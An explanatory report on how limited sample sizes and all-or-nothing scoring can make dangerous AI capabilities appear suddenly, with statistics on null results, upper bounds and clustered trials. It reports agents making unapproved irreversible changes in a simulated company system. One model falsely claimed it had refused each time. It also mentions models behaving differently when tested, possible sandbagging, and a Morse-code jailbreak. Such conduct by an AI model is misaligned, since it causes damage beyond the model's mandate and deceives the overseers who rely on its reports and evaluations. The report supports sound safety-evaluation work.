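# Sample size and the apparent emergence of dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations

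## Skills, trials and the meanings of sudden emergence

Companies that build large AI models usually test them before release for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators run the model a limited number of times, score the outputs, and use this sample to draw a conclusion about a system that users may run billions of times. The size of the sample therefore affects which abilities a model appears to have and when it appears to gain them.

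Suppose a model completes a certain harmful task once in 10,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who makes 200 attempts has about a 98% chance of seeing no successes. If another team later makes 20,000 attempts, it has an 86% chance of seeing at least one, and it may well report a new ability even though the model has not changed.

### The basic terms

In this report, a *skill* is a type of task that an observer can see a model perform and that a stated test defines and scores. Because the definition depends on the test, writing a program that passes every check is a different skill from writing one that passes half of them. (Some agent products also use the word for packaged files of instructions.) A *dangerous capability* is a skill that could contribute to serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine broad groups of dangerous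 capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the development of other AI systems.

A *prompt* is the input that a model receives, and a *trial* is one scored attempt by the model at one prompt or task. The same task can be posed with many different prompts, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, treat the task and the prompting technique as separate parts of an evaluation. They also include the conditions of the run: the tools available to the model, its budget of text or queries, and settings such as "temperature", which controls how random each choice of the next word is.

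A model's outputs vary by chance, so it can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a single output o is judged to show the behaviour under test (written B(o) = 1). They found many prompts with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01. Even a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) that seems not to work may occasionally succeed if the user keeps sending it.

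For tasks that allow repeated attempts, evaluators often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, usually averaged over tasks. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The skill in the opening example has a pass@1 of 0.01%, a pass@200 of 2% and a pass@10,000 of 63%.

The effect can be large in practice. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If Codex had a 28.8% chance of solving each problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The extra attempts would have added nothing if it always solved the same 28.8% and never the others. The actual result falls between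 these two cases, so a good many problems must have had low but non-zero success rates. One problem printed in the paper had a success rate of 0.5%, which means that a single attempt nearly always fails but 100 attempts have a 39% chance of producing a working program.

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a finite record, and the obvious method, putting the observed success rate into the formula above, gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts from that record contains no success. One minus that share is the estimate:

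1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) carries the same calculation over to jailbreaks. The method needs at least as many attempts as the k it reports on, so 200 attempts cannot yield a pass@10,000. And with no successes it returns exactly zero for every k it can cover. The skill in the opening example has a true pass@100 of about 1%, but most tests of 200 attempts would put it at 0%.

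Pass@k also relies on some way of picking out the successful attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, a version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose one program per problem without running the checks, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. This matters a good deal for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker often learns at once whether attack code has worked, while someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks, if at all.

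### Why a skill may appear rarely

A success rate of one in 10,000 can arise in different ways. The model may attempt the task every time and nearly always fail. It may succeed whenever it attempts the task, but attempt it in only one run in 10,000 and refuse or do something else in the rest. Or it may do the task reliably in response to one prompt in 10,000 and never in response to the others. ("Attempt" here means only producing output aimed at the task.) In all three cases, a test that sends 200 different prompts once each will most likely record 200 failures.

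When a model attempts a task but often fails, the problem is its ability. An average score can mislead because it mixes tasks the model cannot do with tasks it does unreliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that has four attempts at each of ten tasks. The model solves nine tasks at least once but none all four times. Its "ceiling" is 90% and its "floor" is zero, and the average gives little information about either.

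The success rate below which a model is said to lack an ability is partly a choice. A program that picked words at random would eventually write a working computer virus, but nobody would call it a skilled hacker. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, excludes such lucky guesses by treating a task as effectively impossible for a model when its success rate is below about 0.023, roughly the upper bound on the rate after 128 straight failures. That convention is sensible for studying what training adds to a model, but the threshold is much too high for dangerous capabilities. The skill in the opening example has a success rate about 230 times lower than the threshold and would still appear about 100 times in a million attempts.

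If a model rarely attempts a task it could do, that reflects its disposition, or *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives this distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of test performance, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability always raises this probability. For propensities, the paper multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so that success is likely only while the tendency stays within a band. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of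 $30 is worth the most on average, but a reckless or over-cautious model will miss it, however good its arithmetic.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one tendency or its opposite, then measured their performance on tasks. Ability and propensity together predicted the results better than either alone. A low score on a persuasion test, for example, may come from a model that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate people. That score gives no assurance about what the model would do if someone trained away its reluctance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that holds back only during tests would attempt the tested behaviour more often in real use, and a larger test of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

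Finally, a skill may look rare because of the evaluator's choice of prompts. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. The case also involves disposition, since the system evidently had the information and its safety training had failed to cover an odd format. But to find the problem before release, someone would have had to think of trying Morse code, because repeating an ordinary prompt a million times would not have revealed it.

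How much danger a given rate represents depends on why the behaviour is rare. If the model usually tries and fails, a malicious user needs thousands of attempts and a way to recognise the one that worked. If it can do the task but usually refuses, further training or a persuasive prompt may make a one-in-10,000 event routine. If it needs a special prompt, the first person to find that prompt can share it with everyone else.

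### Emergence along three different axes

Researchers say an ability "emerges" when it is absent, or at chance level, and then appears. They use the word for graphs with different horizontal axes, and a jump on one graph may not be a jump on another.

Model size has been the most influential axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' performance curve would not have predicted it. The paper measures size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and also by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Each point on its graphs is a separate model. The typical curve stays flat near random guessing and then climbs well above it. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models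 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, and noted that better training data might lower it.

One of their cases shows how easily people can misread the absence of a capability. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might explain this. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

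Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe this definition as the one that academic papers use most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on it, but notes that other researchers dispute the suddenness, arguing that it comes from the choice of score. Berti and colleagues prefer a stricter standard, under which an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact mechanism inside the model explains it. An abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that standard.

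Sudden emergence can also be studied over training time, by comparing saved copies of one model from successive stages of its training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the Pythia models, a family of small open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that started from different random values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run they trace in detail, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring saved copies. Someone who compares only one finished model per size can therefore mistake an unlucky training run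 for a limit set by model size.

The remaining axis is the number of trials, and the model does not change along it. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in public use handle billions a day. A behaviour absent from the test can emerge after release simply because people have made enough attempts. For the skill in the opening example, the chance of having seen it at least once is 2% after 200 attempts, 10% after 1,000 and over 99% after 50,000. With attempts plotted on a logarithmic axis, the curve looks very like an ability switching on, although the success rate per attempt is constant.

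### Why safety researchers took up the idea

If abilities can appear above some model size with no sign of them in smaller models, a dangerous one might arrive without warning. Wei and Bommasani, in *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, asked whether new risks might emerge in future models in the same way. Shevlane and colleagues cited the 2022 paper in arguing that developers could end up with models skilled in deception, cyber-offence or weapons design without seeking those skills. They proposed, among other safeguards, that developers study weaker models before a large training run and try to forecast its results. This safeguard would fail for an ability wholly absent from every weaker model, but it could still work for one that weaker models show once in 10,000 attempts, provided that someone runs a large enough test or finds a better measure than counting successes.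 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the unpredictable emergence of new capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing risk.

A report of a new capability can mean that the model changed, that the test changed, or that a gradual change crossed a detection limit. Suppose again that an evaluator makes 200 attempts. If a new model's success rate has jumped from one in 10,000 to one in two, the model has changed in a way that matters. If the evaluator has instead moved to 20,000 attempts with the rate still at one in 10,000, or has found a better prompt for the old model, the test has changed. And if the rate has risen tenfold with each of two successive models, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and then to one in 100, the same 200 attempts will detect the skill with probabilities of 2%, 18% and 87%. The last model will seem to have acquired the skill suddenly, even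 though it grew at a steady pace. Actual releases often combine a new model, new tools and more attempts, and then evaluators cannot tell from the headline score which explanation is right.

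## What it shows when a test finds nothing

A *null result* occurs when the tested behaviour never appears. It supports an upper limit on how often the behaviour appears, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. The limit depends mainly on the number of trials.

If each of n independent trials shows the behaviour with probability p, the chance of a null result is one minus pass@n:

(1 − p)^n

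At p = 0.001, a test of 313 trials has about a 73% chance of finding nothing. That is a realistic size, since StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, contains 313 prompts.

### An upper bound on the success rate

An evaluator does not know p and wants to learn about it, so the reasoning has to run the other way. If the true rate were ε or more, the chance of n failures in a row would be at most (1 − ε)^n. When that chance is 5% or less, the evaluator can reject every rate from ε upwards, at a 5% risk of error. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, sets out this argument. The lowest rate that the evaluator can reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

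1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, upper bound at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for all but the smallest tests. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. For zero successes in 520 trials, the exact bound is 0.574%, or roughly one in 174, and the approximation is 0.577%. The approximation is poor with very few trials. For zero successes in five trials, the exact bound is 45%, but 3/n is 60%.

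Lowering the bound takes many more trials. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging the safety of whole AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to put the rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The 200 attempts in the opening example would give a bound of about 1.5%, some 150 times the model's true rate. That bound is correct, but an evaluator who worries about one-in-10,000 events learns very little from it.

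The 95% means that if evaluators ran many tests of the same size and computed the bound each time, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that this is not a probability for the rate itself. To get one, an evaluator needs a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. After 520 failures, the average estimate would be about 0.1% under the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that Chang uses, and about 0.2% under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Neither is zero, and Chang's main conclusion is that a finite record can support the claim that a rate is below some ε, but never that it is zero.

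The calculation also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. An evaluator might instead restart the count after every harmful output and stop at the first run of 299 clean trials. A model with a true rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of getting through the first 299 trials without a harmful output, but it has about an 80% chance of producing a clean run of that length within 3,000 trials. For tests without a fixed length, Chang uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

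### How far a null result should change an opinion

The bound excludes high rates, but it does not tell a regulator how much safer to consider the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour in order to find it.) Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate p_u, and under the other at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. The worked examples set p_s at half of p_u, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio of a null result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

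Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence.

AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a test of that size, if the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and a null result should lower a 50% suspicion that the model is unacceptable to about 44%. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the suspicion falls from 50% to 7%. The null result is strong evidence in the second case because an unacceptable model would have been expected to produce about five harmful outputs. Kaur wrote the paper partly to counter the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports Kaur's position for common harms.

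The number of clean trials that each standard of evidence requires, by Kaur's calculation, grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm:

| Standard | Harm in 1 of 100 outputs | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an unacceptable model halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
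| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on the stakes and the prior odds. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O. Release is the better choice once Λ₀ falls to 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay therefore needs Λ₀ to be 1/100 or lower, which requires the bottom row.

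Solving the same formula for the harm rate gives the point below which no feasible test can meet the standard. With at most N trials, a required ratio of τ, and r = p_s/p_u, it is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur takes N = 100,000 and requires only that the odds halve, which puts p_min at about one in 72,000. For a rarer harm, 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should then turn to other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. The paper does not claim that help with biological weapons, or any other particular harm, falls below p_min, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

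The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and it may be too low for short text outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) generated 10,000 outputs for each of only 313 prompts, or more than three million per model, though the models were small. For an agent task that takes hours and needs a fresh simulated network each time, even 100 trials may be a lot. With N = 100, the boundary would be 1.4%.

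Kaur also calculates when one harmful output is stronger evidence than a null result. The likelihood ratio for exactly one harmful output in n trials is (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1). In the 520-prompt test with rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, this is 1.54, which would raise a 50% suspicion to about 61%, whereas a null result would lower it only to 44%. One harmful output is the stronger evidence when p_u is below about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], or one in 750 for a test of this size, and the weaker evidence when p_u is above it.

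In one of Kaur's examples, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm at a 1% harm rate. But an unacceptable model would produce about 5.2 harmful outputs in such a test and an acceptable one about 2.6, so a single harmful output is also evidence that the model is acceptable, though weaker than a clean run. The example has no bearing on whether the model can produce the output at all. A reproducible failure is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, but a null result is little evidence that it can't if the behaviour is rare.

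A null result from skilled testers can be more informative than one from a fixed list of prompts. To account for skilled testing, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a whole testing campaign succeeds against an unacceptable model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable ninefold, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If they are 90% and 85%, even five unsuccessful campaigns reduce the odds by less than that. These values are illustrative. To measure the first probability, a developer has to run the campaign on a model known to have the capability, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the result. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers.

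### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur then compared these requirements with the sizes of eight public test suites, which run from 250 prompts to 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of missing a harm below 5% if it appears in one output in 100, but none is large enough if it appears in one in 1,000. At that rate, StrongREJECT would miss the harm 73% of the time, AdvBench 59%, and SafetyBench, the largest of the eight, 12%. SafetyBench would have to be more than 140 times its present size to meet the same standard for a harm that appears in one output in 100,000.

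Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. In Kaur's simulations, the chance of detecting that fall ranged from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a new model's harm rate is below 1% without being able to show that it is safer than the old one.

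The audit covers only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates and did not run the suites on any model. The suites also measure different things. The 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that a model should accept, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Other assumptions would change the percentages, but only very different ones would make 520 prompts enough to test for a harm that occurs at a rate of one in 10,000.

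### Two experiments with rare failures

A test that finds nothing can also look like a change in behaviour. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) calls this the *empty-tail artefact* and describes a case from the study's own data. Mao wanted to see whether models would explain a failure at greater length as failures became rarer. Three small open models called a software tool repeatedly, and Mao made the tool fail at one of eight rates, from one call in five to one in 10,000. Mao expected the explanations to lengthen at first and then collapse once failures were too rare to stand out from noise.

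The experiment had 240 combinations of model, failure rate and instructions, with at most 50 trials each. The tool never failed in any of the 90 combinations at the three lowest failure rates, so the models had no failures to explain. On a graph of average explanation length, this looked just like the predicted collapse. The same graph, read from the lowest failure rate upward, would have appeared to show a response emerging abruptly. The formula predicts this absence of failures. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, 50 trials contain no failure 95% of the time.

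Mao then ran the 90 combinations again with one failure planted in each. When the models had to explain every failure at once, the average explanation peaked at 28 words at a failure rate of one in 20, then levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates instead of collapsing as before. Even the remaining rise and plateau may be noise, since a regression on the individual failures could not distinguish the curve from a flat line. Mao recommends counting the events at each point before interpreting the curve. This check applies just as well to tests of dangerous capabilities, although the rare event here was a planted tool failure and not something a model did.

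*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) studied rare events that the models themselves caused. The experiment gave nine models 20 office tasks in a simulated company system, such as correcting contract prices or reassigning customer cases, and repeated most of them 8, 16 or 32 times per model, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started from a fresh copy of the company's database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded damage if the model had made an irreversible change outside the scope of the task.

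In one task the agent had to reopen an incident report and then push through a technical change that lacked the required approval. The correct response was to reopen the report and stop before making the change. Every model caused damage on this task, at rates from 1 run in 16 to 12 in 16, but no model did so on every run of this or any other task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and an auditor would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

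Among the four models Khurdi used to develop the tasks, 13 model-task pairs showed damage. On average, a single run of one of these pairs showed no damage 80% of the time. For three models held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but it is based on five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set in advance. Both figures probably understate how often a single run shows no damage even though the model can cause it, because they include only pairs that showed damage in their few runs.

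Most model-task pairs never showed damage, but many had only eight runs, and zero in eight is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. Qwen3 32B, on a task about service agreements, caused no damage in its first eight runs and then caused damage in one of 16 further runs. If its true rate is one in 16, eight runs will show no damage 60% of the time.

Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage some of the time, so the study does not measure how common such failures are in ordinary use. It also does not rule out tasks that always fail. None of the five damaging pairs in the confirmation group always failed, but Khurdi notes that the exact bound still allows a rate of up to 45%.

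### Trials that are not independent

The formula (1 − p)^n requires independent trials, and repeated attempts at one prompt often fall short of that. Suppose one prompt in 100 always elicits a behaviour and the other 99 never do. A test that sends 100 randomly chosen prompts once each finds nothing 37% of the time. A test that picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times finds nothing 99% of the time. Both make 100 attempts and the average rate is 1% in both. (If the evaluator cares only about that one prompt, the 100 attempts are perfectly good trials.)

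Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between prompts, as opposed to between attempts at the same prompt. It is 0 for independent attempts and 1 in the example just given. With m attempts per prompt, n trials carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Ten prompts with 100 attempts each make 1,000 trials, but with ρ = 0.1 they are worth only about 92. For a single prompt the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out, so at ρ = 0.1 no amount of repetition makes one prompt worth more than ten trials. That paper had language models rate the same items ten times each, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

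Clustering of this kind is common in AI evaluations:

- *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With a correlation of 0.171, they were worth about 1,716 independent responses.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, draws about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation is about 0.9, which shrinks the effective sample about 40-fold, to roughly 130.
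- *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs. At temperature zero, repeated runs gave almost identical answers, so counting every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

None of these studies measured rare dangerous behaviour, for which the correlation could be higher or lower.

The effective sample size is approximate, so putting it into (1 − p)^n can give a misleading result. For one prompt with 100 attempts, an average rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the effective size is about 9, which gives a 91% chance of a null result. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own rate drawn from a smooth distribution, gives 79%. Treating the attempts as independent gives 37%. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact bound together with one from a model that represents the clusters directly.

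Mao's empty cells are probably clustered too. The program used one random seed for all 30 combinations at each failure rate, so the combinations at each rate seem to have shared a single schedule of failures. All 90 cells would be empty about 9% of the time if they were independent, but 92% of the time if they shared three schedules.

Clustering also makes it important to state what a reported count refers to. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate how often users would receive one.

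### What the bound applies to

Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on more than the model, so an upper bound on it holds only for the conditions of the test.

Angell and colleagues sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When they took one output per request, always choosing the likeliest next word, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they took 10,000 random outputs per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and a judge that wrongly flagged one output in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. The judge cannot have made false alarms at that rate for every model, though, because it flagged an answer from Olmo 3 7B on only 18% of requests.

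Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A million trials of the original wording with no harmful answers would have set a tight upper bound on the probability for that wording only.

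Kaur argues that a null result puts no limit on how often harmful cases occur in use unless some further assumption links the test to use. All the harmful cases might lie among prompts that the test almost never draws and users send all the time. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user messages. On a scale of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the user messages. This is weak evidence about malicious users, whose requests may look much more like the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

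A change in scoring alone can create or remove a null result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. A single judge model then scored the responses under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge rated 0.0% of MiniMax M2's responses harmful under one wording and 4.2% under two others. From the first result, the exact bound would put the harm rate below about 0.8%. Zhang had no human ratings to show which wording was right, so the 0.0% could be too low or the 4.2% too high.

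A scorer who reads only an agent's transcript can miss the harm. In Khurdi's study, Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs and reported in all 12 that it had refused. A judge relying on those reports would have recorded 12 safe refusals.

The bound likewise applies only to the tools and budget used in the test. A null result for a model with no internet access and an hour of computing time gives no bound for the same model with a browser and a week. The bound also covers only the skills that the evaluator thought to score, and estimating how many others remain unseen requires different methods. If a model underperforms on purpose during tests, the inference from a null result is invalid.

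## How sampling and scoring can turn gradual improvement into a jump

The upper bound from a null result applies to a single model, but evaluators usually test a series of models. When a success follows several null results, they may conclude that the newest model has gained a skill the others lacked. That conclusion can be wrong even if they ran every test correctly, because a gradual rise in the true success rate looks sudden when it crosses the test's detection limit. The model at which this happens depends partly on the test's sample size.

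### A gradual rise in a small test

Take four successive models that complete a task with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Each is ten times as reliable as the one before, and nothing special happens at any of them. What an evaluator sees depends on the number of trials:

| Success rate | Expected successes in 100 trials | Chance of any success in 100 trials | Chance of any success in 10,000 trials |
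|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 100 trials per model, there is a 90% chance that the first success comes from the third or fourth model. The evaluator may well then report that the skill emerged at that model size. With 10,000 trials per model, the first model will probably succeed at least once, and the second almost certainly will.

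Any test of this kind goes from missing a skill to finding it over a fairly narrow range of success rates. With n trials, the chance of at least one success reaches 5% at a rate of about 0.05/n and 95% at about 3/n, roughly 58 times higher. A skill that improves tenfold with each model crosses that range within two models. Adding trials moves the range to lower rates but does not widen it, so a larger test finds the skill earlier but just as abruptly. A larger test can also measure the rise, because in 10,000 trials the four models would average 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 successes.

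Even exact rates can look like a jump on a graph. On an ordinary percentage scale, the first three models are close to the axis at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and the fourth is well above them at 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the four points form a straight line. But a logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so an evaluator who sees no successes has to plot the upper bound on the success rate instead, which is about 3% for 100 trials.

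None of this shows that any real skill improved gradually. If the success rate had been exactly zero for three models and 0.1 for the fourth, a test of 100 trials could easily have produced the same scores. To distinguish gradual improvement from a jump, researchers need many more trials or a score that measures partial progress.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Scoring can produce a jump even with unlimited trials. Many tests give credit only if the model gets every step of a task right. If there are L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy on the whole task is

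p^L

For a task of ten steps, the results are:

| Success rate per step | Steps right on average | Accuracy on the whole task | Chance of any success in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | almost 100% |

The success rate per step rises evenly, but more than two-thirds of the gain in accuracy comes from the last increase. A small test exaggerates this jump. When the model gets half of all steps right, it still has a 91% chance of scoring zero in 100 trials.

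Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, because a model usually scores one point if it assigns its highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise. If the strongest wrong option stays at 32% while the right option rises from 20% to 25%, 30% and 35% over four models, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives such thresholds as the mechanism behind many claims that apparent jumps come from the metric (the scoring rule). But averaging over many questions smooths out the steps, so the score on a whole test will jump only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

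The formula p^L also describes long tasks for AI agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies it to results from METR, a research organisation that rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need. In Ord's model, every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. Doubling the length therefore squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate the number of steps at which success falls to 50%, which is ln 0.5 / ln p. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles that number from about 69 to 138, although the improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps.

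Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running total as new words came in. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3 32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, and declined further when the researchers planted errors in earlier turns. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

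Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish a later conclusion by Ord, quoted in the paper, that agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, and each has a constant risk of failure, the average curve will look as though the risk were falling. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. If risks are constant, runs are independent and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the first release of METR's data, Zhao's estimates for five leading models depart from this rule in the direction of a rising risk, but loosely measured task difficulty could have the same effect. So p^L explains why success on long tasks can rise sharply,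 but the value of p from a short test may poorly predict when it will.

### Rescoring the same outputs

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used sampling and scoring together to explain the jumps that Wei and colleagues had described. They started from the finding that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is a power of the number of parameters N, the probability of getting a token right is

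p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

with c positive and α negative. This probability rises smoothly with N, and accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about p^L. An alternative score is *token edit distance*, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is about L(1 − p), so when p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on a ten-token answer, it falls steadily from 5 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent.

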